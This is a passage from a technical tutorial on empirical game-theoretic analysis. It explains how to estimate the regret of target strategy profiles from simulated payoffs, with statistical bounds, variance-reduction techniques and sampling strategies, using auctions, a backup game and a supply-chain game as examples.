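The product is the probability that particular opponents draw particular policies. The fraction, called a multinomial coefficient, counts the ways of assigning the policies to the opponents that give the same counts. The regret of the mixture is the highest deviation payoff minus what the mixture itself earns:

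$$\epsilon(\sigma) = \max_p u_p(\sigma) - \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j(\sigma).$$

Suppose the target in the three-bidder auction is for each bidder to offer 0.3 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. One bidder's two opponents both offer 0.3 with probability 0.8² = 0.64, both offer 0.5 with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and make one offer of each with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The 2 is the multinomial coefficient, since either opponent could be the one offering 0.5.

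| The two opponents bid | Probability | Payoff at 0.3 | Payoff at 0.5 | Payoff at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.64 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.32 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| **Deviation payoff** | | **48.74** | **42.85** | **28.16** |

The mixture earns 0.8 × 48.74 + 0.2 × 42.85 = 47.56. A bidder who always offered 0.3 would earn 48.74, so the regret is 1.18. A mixed target can have zero regret only if all the policies it uses have the same deviation payoff, because otherwise a player would gain by dropping the worse ones. Kiekintveld's negative regret applies only to pure profiles, because the best policy in a mixture always earns at least as much as the mixture's average.

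A single check like this takes little arithmetic, but an equilibrium search repeats it many thousands of times. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman made these searches about ten thousand times faster, partly by storing payoffs by opponent counts, as in the table above, so that one set of probabilities serves every policy. They also store logarithms, because with five policies and 33 players some multinomial coefficients no longer fit in a 64-bit integer. They consider it reasonable to store a game with 100 players and six policies. Simulating that game's roughly 97 million profiles would be a much bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

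The number of profiles to simulate depends heavily on the *support* of the target, meaning the policies it uses with positive probability. If a symmetric target has *m* policies in its support, the analyst needs every profile made up of those *m* policies, and every profile in which one player uses an outside policy and the rest use policies from the support. That comes to

$$\binom{n+m-1}{n} + (k-m)\binom{n+m-2}{n-1}.$$

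For 20 players and ten policies:

| Policies in the support | Profiles to simulate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 1,701 |
| 4 | 11,011 |
| 5 | 54,901 |
| All 10 | 10,015,005 |

An analyst who wants to test only one mixture can avoid most of this by simulating the mixture directly. In each run, every player except the deviator draws its policy at random with the target probabilities, and the analyst averages the deviator's payoff over the runs. In the example, this takes ten sets of runs, one for each policy the deviator could use, however many policies are in the support. But the averages hold only for those probabilities. With the full set of profiles, the analyst can calculate the regret of any other mixture of the same policies without new simulations, which helps if the target fails and the designer wants to adjust it.

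A designed program that makes random choices as it runs, such as a network node that waits a random time before resending a message, doesn't need any of this, because it is a single policy and the simulator makes the random choices.

### Verdicts from an incomplete table

Analysts often have to draw conclusions before they have simulated every profile. Wellman and colleagues classify possible equilibria using the profiles simulated so far, ignoring sampling error. A profile is a *candidate* if the table is complete for the policies it uses, its regret among those policies is within the threshold, and no deviation simulated so far gains more than the threshold. A deviation that gains more *refutes* it. A candidate is *confirmed* once the analyst has simulated all its deviations.

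Suppose an analyst has only the eight rows of the five-bidder table and a threshold of 1. The second row refutes everyone bidding 0.3, and more simulations of the other policies can't change that. Everyone bidding 0.7 is an unconfirmed candidate, because the analyst has simulated that profile but neither of the two deviations from it. It probably won't be confirmed, since a bidder at 0.7 did much worse than one at 0.5 in every row that has both. But those rows don't refute it, because none of them shows a single bidder deviating from that profile. Everyone bidding 0.5 isn't a candidate yet, because the analyst hasn't simulated that profile.

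Confirming that a target profile is an equilibrium requires simulating every deviation, but a single profitable deviation is enough to refute it. Jordan and colleagues use the largest gain found so far as a lower bound on regret. This bound can only rise as the analyst simulates more deviations, and it equals the regret once all of them have been simulated. If the analyst stops early and the largest gain is 1.6, the regret is at least 1.6 but could be higher.

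Refuting a mixed target normally requires simulating the deviation against every combination of opponents, but some combinations are too unlikely to matter much. Suppose the target has each of five bidders offer 0.3 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 with probability 0.1. The profiles in the table contribute 36.3 to the deviation payoff of 0.5 and 35.3 to that of 0.3. The missing profiles can't lower the first figure, because a bidder who never offers more than a good is worth to it can't lose money. Opponents produce the missing profiles for 0.3 with a probability of only 0.0037, so a bidder at 0.3 would have to earn about 280 in them on average to close the gap, and the most it earns anywhere in the table is 37.6. The target therefore fails any strict test, even though the table covers only five of the eleven profiles needed to compute its regret exactly.

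If the analyst adds a policy to the list, each confirmed equilibrium becomes a candidate again until the analyst has simulated a deviation from it to the new policy.

If the target fails and the analyst looks for a replacement, refuting every candidate doesn't prove that there is no equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues describe a three-player game with policies A, B and C. The analyst has simulated every profile except the one where each player uses a different policy. Everyone using A is an equilibrium if only A and B are allowed, but a player gains by switching to C. Everyone using B is an equilibrium if only B and C are allowed, but a player gains by switching to A. Everyone using C is an equilibrium if only A and C are allowed, but a player gains by switching to B. All three candidates fail, but the game still has an equilibrium in which players mix all three policies, and the analyst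 can't compute it without the missing profile.

### Predicting payoffs instead of simulating them

Analysts can also fill gaps in the table by *regression*, fitting a formula or a neural network to the simulated payoffs and using it to predict the missing ones. Wellman and colleagues show how the predictions can be wrong by adding a fourth policy, bidding 0.4, to the three-bidder auction. When the other two bid 0.3, a bidder earns 51.5 by bidding 0.3 and 44.2 by bidding 0.5. The simplest prediction for 0.4 is the average, 47.85, but in their simulation the bidder at 0.4 earned 50.48.

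Everyone bidding 0.3 still passes the test, because 50.48 is below 51.5, but the margin is only about 1.0 instead of the predicted 3.65. If the target had earned 49, it would have passed under the prediction but failed under the simulation.

Straight-line interpolation is particularly unsuited to this test. An average of two payoffs can't exceed the larger of them, so if neither 0.3 nor 0.5 beats the target, interpolation will never predict that a policy between them does. The most profitable deviation can easily lie between two policies on the list, since bidding too little and bidding too much both reduce profit. A curve can allow for this. A parabola through the three payoffs for 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 predicts 48.85 for 0.4, which is closer to the true payoff than the straight-line estimate but still too low.

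In the five-bidder auction, where the corresponding payoffs are 37.6, 39.2 and 26.7, the same kind of parabola peaks at a bid of about 0.42, with a payoff of 40.3. If that estimate were right, the regret of everyone bidding 0.3 would be about 2.7 instead of 1.6. The fitted curve is a good reason to simulate 0.42 next, but it isn't enough evidence to report 2.7 as the regret.

*A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players* (Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman, 2018) uses the number of players choosing each policy as the input to the regression, so that it can learn from similar profiles. In a game with 100 players, for example, it should make little difference whether 36 or 37 opponents use a given policy. The method needs no fixed set of profiles, so the analyst can spread the simulation runs widely. It also uses the payoffs of every policy in each simulated profile, whereas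 deviation-preserving reduction, described in the previous section, often uses the payoff of only one.

The first models Wiedenbeck and colleagues built predicted payoffs well on average but were surprisingly bad at finding equilibria. They traced the problem to profiles in which no player or only one player uses some policy. Such profiles are rare in a random sample, so the models had little data on them, but every deviation from a pure target is a profile of this kind. With 100 players and three policies, checking a pure target depends on three of the 5,151 profiles, and a random sample of 100 profiles has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Wiedenbeck and colleagues fixed this by simulating many more of these profiles. Low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable for a stability test. A tester should check how large the error is at the target and its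 deviations.

Even an accurate model can give wrong deviation payoffs for a mixture if the analyst evaluates it only once, at the most typical profile. This was the fastest alternative that Wiedenbeck and colleagues tried to the full sum over opponents, which is too long to compute in a large game. In the mixed equilibrium of the previous section's pool of 25 operators, one or two operators typically cheat. At that profile the files are safe and cheating looks better than following, because the shortcut misses the small chance of being the fifth cheat. Averaging the model's predictions over many random profiles avoids this bias. The averages fluctuate too much for most algorithms that search for equilibria, but that matters less when the analyst only needs to check one mixture.

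Models can also learn deviation payoffs directly, as Sokota and colleagues did with neural networks. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) extends this approach to games in which players have private information. It defines one deviation payoff for a player who doesn't yet know its private information and another for a player who does. The regret for the operators with expensive disks was 0.25 or 0.5 depending on which of these was used.

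Gatchel and Wiedenbeck (2023), in *Learning Parameterized Families of Games*, fit a single model to a family of games that differ in features such as the number of players. Such a model could estimate how the regret of bidding 0.3 changes with the number of bidders, the number of goods and the spread of their valuations. If only the number of bidders varies, the analyst can simulate each auction directly, since testing the four-bidder auction takes three profiles. When several features vary at once, there may be thousands of auctions to test, so the analyst can use the model to find the conditions under which the target is close to failing, and simulate the target and its deviations there.

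## How many simulation runs the estimates need

Each entry in a payoff table is an average over a limited number of runs, so chance can make a tester pass a design that should fail, or fail one that should pass. Both errors can happen in the backup game, where following always earns 10, while a lone cheat earns 12 in a month without an audit and −3 in a month with one. Cheating looks profitable whenever audits fall in fewer than 2 out of every 15 simulated months.

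Suppose a tester with a regret threshold of zero simulates 100 months. If audits come one month in ten, cheating gains 0.5 a month, but the simulation has about a 12% chance of containing 14 or more audits, which would lead the tester to wrongly pass the design. If audits come two months in ten, cheating loses 1 a month, but the simulation has about a 5% chance of containing 13 or fewer audits, which would lead the tester to wrongly fail the design. With 1,000 months, the chance of either error drops below one in a thousand.

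This tester checks only one alternative. If a tester checks ten, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

### Why estimated regret tends to be too high

Regret is the largest of several gains, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually one that chance has pushed up. Suppose ten alternative policies all earn the same as the designed policy, so the true regret is zero. If the tester estimates each payoff with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, the best-looking alternative appears to gain about 1.54 on average, because that is the average of the largest of ten such errors. The error in the designed policy's own payoff shifts all ten gains equally and averages zero, so it doesn't cancel the bias.

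James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures, in which the largest error averages 0.56 standard deviations with two alternatives, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The bias grows slowly with the number of alternatives. Quadrupling the runs halves the bias, because it halves the standard deviation of every average.

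Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the bias is never downward. The tester picks the policy with the highest estimated payoff, so its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the policy with the highest true payoff. The latter estimate is right on average, so the highest estimate averages at least as much as the highest true payoff. To get the regret, the tester subtracts the target's estimated payoff, which is also right on average, so estimated regret averages at least as much as true regret.

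The bias is largest when the policies are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give revised figures for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the estimates apart, the estimate for the apparent best exceeds its true value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If they are three apart, the excess is 0.07. The bias in estimated regret is smaller, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first case, because true regret is measured against the best policy, whose true payoff is higher than the winner's when a worse policy wins.

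A tester can correct for the selection by simulating the target and the best-looking deviation again with fresh runs. The new estimate of that deviation's gain is right on average. Regret is the largest gain from any deviation, so the new estimate is on average no higher than the true regret, whereas the original estimate is on average at least as high as the true regret. If the two estimates are far apart, the tester needs more runs.

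### From payoff errors to regret errors

A table is a *uniform approximation* with error ε if every payoff in it is within ε of the true value. Write $u$ for the true payoffs in the restricted game and $\hat u$ for the estimates. In the worst case, the table overstates what player $i$ would get from a deviation $p$ by ε and understates what the player gets now by ε:

$$\hat u_i(p,\sigma_{-i}) - \hat u_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \left[u_i(p,\sigma_{-i})+\varepsilon\right] - \left[u_i(\sigma)-\varepsilon\right] \;=\; \left[u_i(p,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\right] + 2\varepsilon .$$

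If every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value, the estimated gain from any deviation is within 2ε of the true gain, because a gain is the difference between two payoffs. The largest gain is then also off by at most 2ε, so the estimated regret is within 2ε of the true regret. The same bound holds for mixed profiles, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of payoffs in the table, and an average of errors that are all at most ε is at most ε.

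In the five-bidder auction, the regret of 1.6 was the difference between estimated payoffs of 39.2 and 37.6. If each estimate could be off by 0.8, both true payoffs could be 38.4, and the gain would be zero. The tester needs ε below 0.8 to be sure the gain is real.

The same argument shows what happens to a whole set of equilibria. Write Γ for the restricted game, Γ̂ for the empirical game, and $E_x$ for the set of profiles whose regret is at most $x$. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that

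$$E_0(\Gamma) \;\subseteq\; E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat\Gamma) \;\subseteq\; E_{4\varepsilon}(\Gamma).$$

Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, state that a profile with regret γ in either the true game or the table has regret of at most γ + 2ε in the other. An exact equilibrium of the true game has zero regret, so its regret in the table is at most 2ε, which gives the first inclusion. A profile with regret of at most 2ε in the table has regret of at most 4ε in the true game, which gives the second. An analyst who keeps every profile with estimated regret up to 2ε therefore keeps every true equilibrium and no profile with true regret above 4ε.

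The standard bound depends on the largest error anywhere in the table, even if that error hardly affects the profile being tested. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, tighten the bound for two-player games by weighting each error by the probability that the opponent plays the corresponding policy. In three artificial games, this and related bounds were four to six times tighter than the standard one.

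Payoff errors can also be weighted by probability for the previous section's mixed target. Under that target, a bidder's two opponents both offer 0.5 only 4% of the time. Suppose the payoffs against that pair of offers are off by 5 and all the others by 0.5. The standard bound on the error in regret is twice the largest payoff error, or 2 × 5 = 10. The weighted error is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.68, so the error in regret is at most 2 × 0.68 = 1.36. For a pure target, payoffs at profiles more than one deviation away have zero weight.

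### Choosing the number of runs

The tester can use *Hoeffding's inequality* to work out how many runs a given ε requires. If a single run's payoff always lies in a range of width $c$, then by this inequality the average of $m$ independent runs differs from the expected payoff by more than ε with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/c^2}$.

The table contains many payoffs, and the tester wants all of them to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one average misses is no more than the sum of the chances that each one does. Let |Γ| be the number of payoffs that the tester estimates and δ the probability of failure that the tester will tolerate. Then $2|\Gamma|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/c^2}$ must be at most δ, and solving for $m$ gives the number of runs for each profile:

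$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c^2 \ln(2|\Gamma|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) introduced this kind of guarantee for empirical games, with a slightly different correction for the number of payoffs. Take the three-bidder table of ten profiles, which has 18 payoffs, and rescale the payoffs of individual runs to lie between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.05, the bound requires:

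| What the tester estimates | Payoffs | Profiles | ε | Runs per profile | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 18 | 10 | 0.05 | 1,316 | 13,160 |
| One target and two deviations | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 958 | 2,874 |
| Whole table | 18 | 10 | 0.01 | 32,897 | 328,970 |
| One target and two deviations | 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 23,938 | 71,814 |

An ε of 0.05 still leaves the regret uncertain by 0.1, a tenth of the payoff range. Reducing the error to one-fifth of its size takes 25 times as many runs.

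Raising the confidence level or the number of payoffs increases the runs per profile much less, because both enter the formula only through a logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the first figure in the table from 1,316 runs to 2,099. A symmetric game with twenty players and five policies has 44,275 payoffs, and estimating all of them at ε = 0.05 takes 2,878 runs per profile, just over twice as many as for the 18-payoff table. The game has 10,626 profiles, however, so the total is over 30 million runs. Checking one pure target in that game takes only 5,300 runs, with 1,060 for each of five profiles.

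The correction for many payoffs requires independent runs, but the errors in different payoffs can be correlated. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues give the example of a game in which every player earns more on snowy days than on rainy ones, so a sample with too much snow makes all the estimates too high. The bound still holds if the tester draws the weather independently for each run. If disk prices in the backup game drift from month to month, however, 1,000 consecutive months amount to one run, so the tester needs to simulate many separate histories.

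When errors are correlated, adding up the failure chances overstates the overall risk. The same 2019 paper offers an alternative that uses Rademacher averages to bound all the errors at once and exploit their correlation. However, this bound has a larger fixed term. At δ = 0.1, a table would need at least 50 million payoffs before the version calculated from the data could do better than adding up the failure chances, so it is of little use for testing a single target.

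### Taking the variance into account

Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of the payoffs, which is 15 in the backup game (from −3 to 12). With audits one month in ten, the tester needs ε = 0.25 to be sure of detecting the gain of 0.5. The formula then gives 7,888 months for the two payoffs, although the chance of missing the gain was already below one in a thousand with 1,000 months.

The bound is this cautious because it has to hold even for the noisiest payoff that the range allows, one that jumps between the two ends of the range with equal probability and so has a variance of $c^2/4$. It is loose when the variance is far below that, according to *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022). *Bennett's inequality* uses the variance as well as the range. Write $v$ for the largest variance of any payoff in the table. The number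 of runs per profile is then

$$m \;\ge\; 2\ln\frac{2|\Gamma|}{\delta}\left(\frac{c}{3\varepsilon}+\frac{v}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

In the backup game, the variance of the cheat's monthly payoff is 20.25, against a maximum possible 56.25, and Bennett's bound needs 3,015 months. For the 18-payoff table with payoffs between 0 and 1, the saving depends heavily on the noise:

| Largest standard deviation | Runs per profile, ε = 0.05 | Runs per profile, ε = 0.01 |
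|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 141 | 1,755 |
| 0.3 | 562 | 12,282 |
| 0.5 (the maximum) | 1,404 | 33,335 |
| Hoeffding, any value | 1,316 | 32,897 |

At the maximum variance, the second term of Bennett's bound equals Hoeffding's bound, and the first term adds a little to it. When the variance is low, the first term matters more. Even a payoff with no measured variance needs some runs, because an event that hasn't happened yet might have a large effect on the average.

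In practice the tester doesn't know the variance and has to estimate it from the same runs. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) adds an allowance for the error in this estimate. It avoids the more familiar intervals based on the normal distribution, which have no guarantee for a finite number of runs.

Those intervals can fail in the backup game when ten simulated months happen to contain no audit. The cheat then earns 12 every month, so the measured variance is zero and the usual interval is exactly 12, although the true payoff is 10.5. Hoeffding's 95% interval for the same data is 12 ± 6.4, which contains the true payoff but is too wide to be much use.

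Areyan Viqueira and colleagues compared the two bounds on ten types of two-player game, with payoffs between −10 and 10 and added noise of up to ±2.5. For the same number of runs, their version of Bennett's bound gave a smaller ε than Hoeffding's in every type of game. They also computed each game's exact equilibria and found that the regret of these equilibria in the estimated table was consistently below the guaranteed maximum of 2ε.

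A small example in the survey by Wellman and colleagues shows how loose the guarantee can be. Two bidders, each with a choice of two policies, compete for two goods. With a payoff range of 28, a largest variance of 13.7 and only 20 runs per profile, Bennett's bound gives an ε of about 5.63, which allows an error of more than 11 in the regret. The equilibrium they found by solving the table had a true regret of just 0.01, though they caution that this sample may have been lucky. Bootstrap intervals, covered in a later section, are usually much narrower but don't come with this kind of guarantee.

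A tester can use the bounds to plan the number of runs when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences and each run takes little compute. When runs take a lot of compute, the tester may have to accept weaker evidence, or run fewer simulations of some profiles by stopping early, as the next section describes.

### Spurious equilibria

A *spurious equilibrium* is a profile that is an equilibrium in the table but not in the true game. Small errors can create one. In the three-bidder table, everyone bidding 0.5 has a regret of only 0.1, and it would have been an exact equilibrium if the estimated payoff for switching to 0.3 had been 0.2 lower.

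Resolving such a small difference just by adding runs takes very many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a bidder's payoff in a single auction has a standard deviation of 30. With 10,000 runs of each profile, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.42, about four times the gap of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take 720,000 runs of each profile. A designer who doesn't care about a gain of 0.1 can avoid these runs by setting a higher threshold.

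Wellman and colleagues measured how often spurious equilibria occur in a larger version of the auction, with three bidders, four goods and three policies (bids of 0, 0.5 and 1). They generated 100 random games, varying how much the bidders valued the goods, and simulated every profile 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 times. In each game they checked which of the 27 pure profiles passed as approximate equilibria, using a threshold based on Bennett's bound for that number of runs. They then used 10,000 runs per profile to decide which of these were real.

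At 100 runs there were many spurious equilibria, and their number fell steadily as the runs increased. This is partly because a tester with few runs has to set a fairly high threshold for estimated regret to avoid rejecting true equilibria, and many of the profiles below that threshold aren't equilibria. With more runs, the tester can lower the threshold without rejecting the true ones.

The same trade-off applies to a single target. If the tester passes any design with an estimated regret of up to 2ε, and every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, a design with zero regret will pass, but one with a regret of 4ε may pass too. At ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a participant who follows a design that passes could be giving up a fifth of the payoff range.

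### Getting more from each run

Sometimes the tester can make the payoffs less noisy instead of simulating more. This matters most when each run is slow, as in the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, an annual contest between trading programs. Six programs compete to buy parts, assemble computers and sell them over a simulated year. A run took seven CPU-hours, so simulating one profile 1,316 times, as in the Hoeffding example, would take one processor over a year.

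Much of the noise came from customer demand. In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2004) explain that the average number of daily customer requests starts anywhere between 80 and 320 and then drifts at random. Demand strongly affects the available profit, so a mediocre policy can look good if demand happened to be high in its runs.

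Wellman, Estelle and colleagues (2005), in *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game*, corrected for this with a *control variate*, a quantity that the tester can observe in each run, that varies along with the payoff, and whose true average the tester knows. They fitted a straight line to the simulated data to predict payoff from demand. They then used the known distribution of demand to work out what each policy would have earned on average. If $y$ is the average payoff over the runs, $x$ the average demand in them, $\mu$ the true average demand and $b$ the slope of the line, the adjusted estimate is

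$$y - b\,(x-\mu).$$

Suppose the true average demand is 200, each extra unit of demand adds 0.1 million to profit, and demand averaged 220 in a policy's runs. The tester subtracts 0.1 × 20 = 2 million from the policy's average profit. Here demand is the control variate and 0.1 million is the slope. In the supply-chain study, this adjustment cut the number of runs needed by up to 50%. With the best slope, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between payoff and control variate, so halving the runs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71.

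In the backup game, the number of audits is a perfect control variate. If 100 simulated months contain 14 audits instead of the expected 10, the cheat's average payoff is 12 − 15 × 0.14 = 9.9, and cheating looks unprofitable. The four extra audits lowered the average by 15 × 0.04 = 0.6 a month. Adding this back gives 10.5, the true payoff. The correction is less exact in real systems, but a tester who knows how often a random event occurs should always use that knowledge.

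The control variate has to be something the players can't influence. If a policy of buying early changed how many computers customers wanted, adjusting for demand would remove part of the policy's real effect. The slope can differ between policies, so the tester may need to estimate it again for each new deviation. Using an old slope doesn't bias the result, because the adjustment still averages zero, but it can lose much of the reduction in variance.

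*Shared random seeds* can remove more of the noise. A simulator gets its chance events from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The tester runs the target and the deviation with the same seeds, so that both face the same conditions, then averages the payoff differences between paired runs. In the backup game, suppose disks fail more often in some months than in others, so that the value of a backup varies. The partner stores the files whether or not the operator cheats, so the operator gets the same value from the backup in both runs, and it cancels out of the difference.

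Sodomka, Collins and Gini (2007), in *Efficient Statistical Methods for Evaluating Trading Agent Performance*, compared the 2005 and 2006 versions of TacTex, a program that plays the supply-chain game, by running both under each of 40 sets of market conditions. The standard deviation of the difference in profit was much smaller than when every run had its own conditions. It was also slightly smaller than with the demand adjustment, which does not correct for randomness in supply and other conditions.

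They converted these standard deviations into numbers of runs with a common rule for planning experiments, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference $g$ whose standard deviation between runs is $s$ takes approximately $7.85\,(s/g)^2$ runs. In the backup game, where $s$ is 4.5 and $g$ is 0.5, this is about 636 months, compared with 3,015 under Bennett's bound. The rule relies on the normal approximation. It also covers only one planned comparison, so a tester checking many deviations needs a stricter false-alarm rate for each.

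The guaranteed bounds also hold with shared seeds, because they allow errors in different payoffs to depend on each other. The tester can apply Bennett's bound directly to the differences. Suppose the tester wants to estimate the regret of one target against two deviations to within 0.1, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the tester bounds each one separately, Bennett's bound requires 409 runs per profile. If shared seeds reduce the standard deviation of the differences to 0.1, the bound on the differences requires 68. Shared seeds also reduce the optimizer's curse, because errors that raise or lower all the payoffs together don't favour any one policy.

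The reduction in runs depends on keeping the two simulations in step. If the cheating program draws one extra random number, every later event in its run may differ from the corresponding event in the target's run, and the noise no longer cancels. Sodomka and colleagues dealt with this by giving each source of chance in the market its own sequence of random numbers, for 37 sequences in all. Programs that make random choices still add noise even when the market conditions are identical, and the tester can reduce that noise only by doing more runs or by controlling the programs' seeds too.

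## Spending simulation runs where they can change the answer

The previous section gives every profile the same number of runs, which is simple to plan but wasteful. In the three-bidder auction, if everyone bids 0.3, a bidder who switches to 0.7 loses 22.6 and one who switches to 0.5 loses 7.3. If the payoffs are equally noisy, detecting the smaller loss takes nearly ten times as many runs, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss. If every profile gets enough runs to detect the smaller loss, the switch to 0.7 gets about ten times the runs it needs.

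### Minimum-regret-first search

*Minimum-regret-first search* looks for a low-regret profile while simulating as little of the table as possible. Jordan and colleagues describe it for a simulator that returns exact payoffs. For every simulated profile, the analyst keeps the earlier lower bound on regret, which is the largest gain from deviating found so far, or zero if no deviation gains. The analyst then simulates a missing deviation from the profile with the lowest bound. This adds a new profile to the list and may raise the bounds of its neighbours. Once a profile has no missing deviations, the analyst records its regret and moves on. When several deviations are missing, the analyst picks the one whose switch (a given player moving to a given policy) has most often raised a payoff so far.

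Suppose the search starts in the three-bidder auction with everyone bidding 0.7. One bidder gains 7.9 by switching to 0.5, so the search moves to that profile. The second bidder to switch gains 9.4 and the third gains 11.2. The profile with everyone at 0.5 has a regret of only 0.1, which the analyst has confirmed after simulating five of the ten profiles. The search then follows the gains from switching to 0.3 and, after simulating eight profiles in total, confirms the equilibrium where everyone bids 0.3.

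Jordan and colleagues compared minimum-regret-first search with a search that repeatedly moves a player to its best response and keeps a list of moves it may not repeat. In random games with five players and ten policies each, minimum-regret-first search examined 37% of the profiles on average before confirming a pure equilibrium, against 42% for the other method. With five policies each, the two methods did not differ significantly. In both sizes of game, minimum-regret-first search confirmed near-equilibria much earlier, which is more useful to an analyst who can tolerate a small regret.

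If the search starts at a target that passes, it simulates only the target and its deviations. If the target fails, the search moves on as soon as it finds a profitable deviation, so a tester who wants the target's full regret has to simulate all of its deviations before the search moves on.

Noise is a bigger problem, because the search has no rule for how many runs each profile should get. Jordan and colleagues compared a version that used 30 runs per profile with *information-gain search*, on a 35-profile model of the supply-chain game with artificial noise. Information-gain search adds runs to the profile whose new data should most change the estimated probabilities of each profile having the lowest regret. It found better profiles for most budgets when the noise had a standard deviation of 3.75 million, about the level in the real simulator. At 10 million, the two methods performed about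 equally well.

### Progressive sampling with pruning

In *progressive sampling*, the analyst adds runs in rounds. After each round the analyst updates the averages, calculates a bound on the error of each one, and *prunes* the payoffs that need no more runs. Mishra and colleagues describe two pruning rules:

- The payoff is already well estimated, meaning that its error bound is at most the target error ε.
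- The profile already has high regret for the player concerned. An estimated regret above twice the current error bound can't come from sampling error alone, so the profile isn't a pure equilibrium and its exact payoff matters little.

Suppose each run's payoff lies between 0 and 1, the target earns 0.6 on average, one alternative earns 0.5 and nine others earn 0.1. By Hoeffding's bound, estimating all 11 payoffs to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 1,218 runs each, or 13,398 in total. A progressive tester could instead plan five rounds, with cumulative totals of 97, 194, 388, 776 and 1,552 runs for each policy still being tested. After the first round the error bound is 0.2. The nine poor alternatives trail the target by about 0.5, more than twice the bound, so the tester can usually drop them at once. Only the target and the close alternative continue to 1,552 runs each, for a total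 of about 4,000 runs.

Those two payoffs get 1,552 runs instead of 1,218 because the tester checks the data five times, and random error could produce a wrong conclusion at each check. The tester therefore has to divide the permitted failure probability among the rounds. A tester who skips this correction and stops as soon as the result looks clear has a higher error rate than the stated one. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* shows that, even in the worst case, progressive sampling under the first rule needs only a factor of log log(*c*/ε) more runs than sampling everything at once, where *c* is the payoff range.

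The savings depend on the game. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues tried a cautious form of pruning that drops a policy only if another policy beats it whatever the opponents do. At a target error of 0.125, this reduced the samples needed in their largest congestion games from 30.5 million to 16.5 million. In the smallest, it raised them from 170,000 to 370,000 because there was little to prune. It also saved nothing in a game where two players race to grab a dollar, since many policies earn the same and none is clearly beaten by another.

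Mishra and colleagues also found an error in the guarantee that the 2020 paper gave for its high-regret rule. In their counterexample, a player earns 2 from one policy and 1 from another, and the target error ε is 0.2. Early runs overestimate the worse policy at 1.45, but its estimated regret is still large enough for the rule to prune it, so the estimate stays at 1.45. Later runs estimate the better policy at 1.8, so the worse policy's regret in the finished table is only 0.35. An analyst who accepted every profile with an estimated regret of up to 2ε = 0.4 would accept this one, although its true regret is 1 and the guarantee promised at most 4ε = 0.8.

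Their repaired rule prunes a payoff only when later changes to the other estimates can't bring its regret back below the level the analyst would accept. A stricter version also covers mixed profiles. Under it, a mixed profile with an estimated regret of γ has a true regret of at most 2ε + 1.5γ. In two-player games with 40 policies per player and a small target error, the repaired rule saved over 50% of the runs that the first rule needed alone, and the stricter version saved over 40%. These savings depended on using a separate error bound for each payoff. Versions that applied the largest bound to the whole table used more runs than the first rule alone.

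When testing a fixed target, the tester should use the high-regret rule to drop losing deviations but keep sampling the target. Unmodified, the rule stops sampling the target's payoff as soon as a deviation clearly beats it. That is enough to reject the target if the threshold is zero, but with a higher threshold the tester also needs to know how much the deviation gains.

### Bounding the regret of one profile

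Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games*, ask how few runs will place a given profile's regret in an interval of width *W*. They treat this as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler chooses which slot machine to play next and learns about each machine only by playing it. Here each machine is a policy, and each play simulates one payoff from using that policy while everyone else follows the target mixture.

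Write $D_i$ for the deviation payoff of policy $i$ and $p_j$ for the target's probability of policy $j$. The gain from deviating to $i$ is $D_i - \sum_j p_j D_j$, so $D_i$ counts with weight $1-p_i$ and every other payoff $D_k$ with weight $p_k$. Call these weights $c_{k,i}$. If policy $k$ has had $T_k$ runs and $g$ measures the noise in a single run, the estimated gain has an error margin of

$$B_i = \sqrt{2g^2 \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\, \sum_k \frac{c_{k,i}^2}{T_k}}.$$

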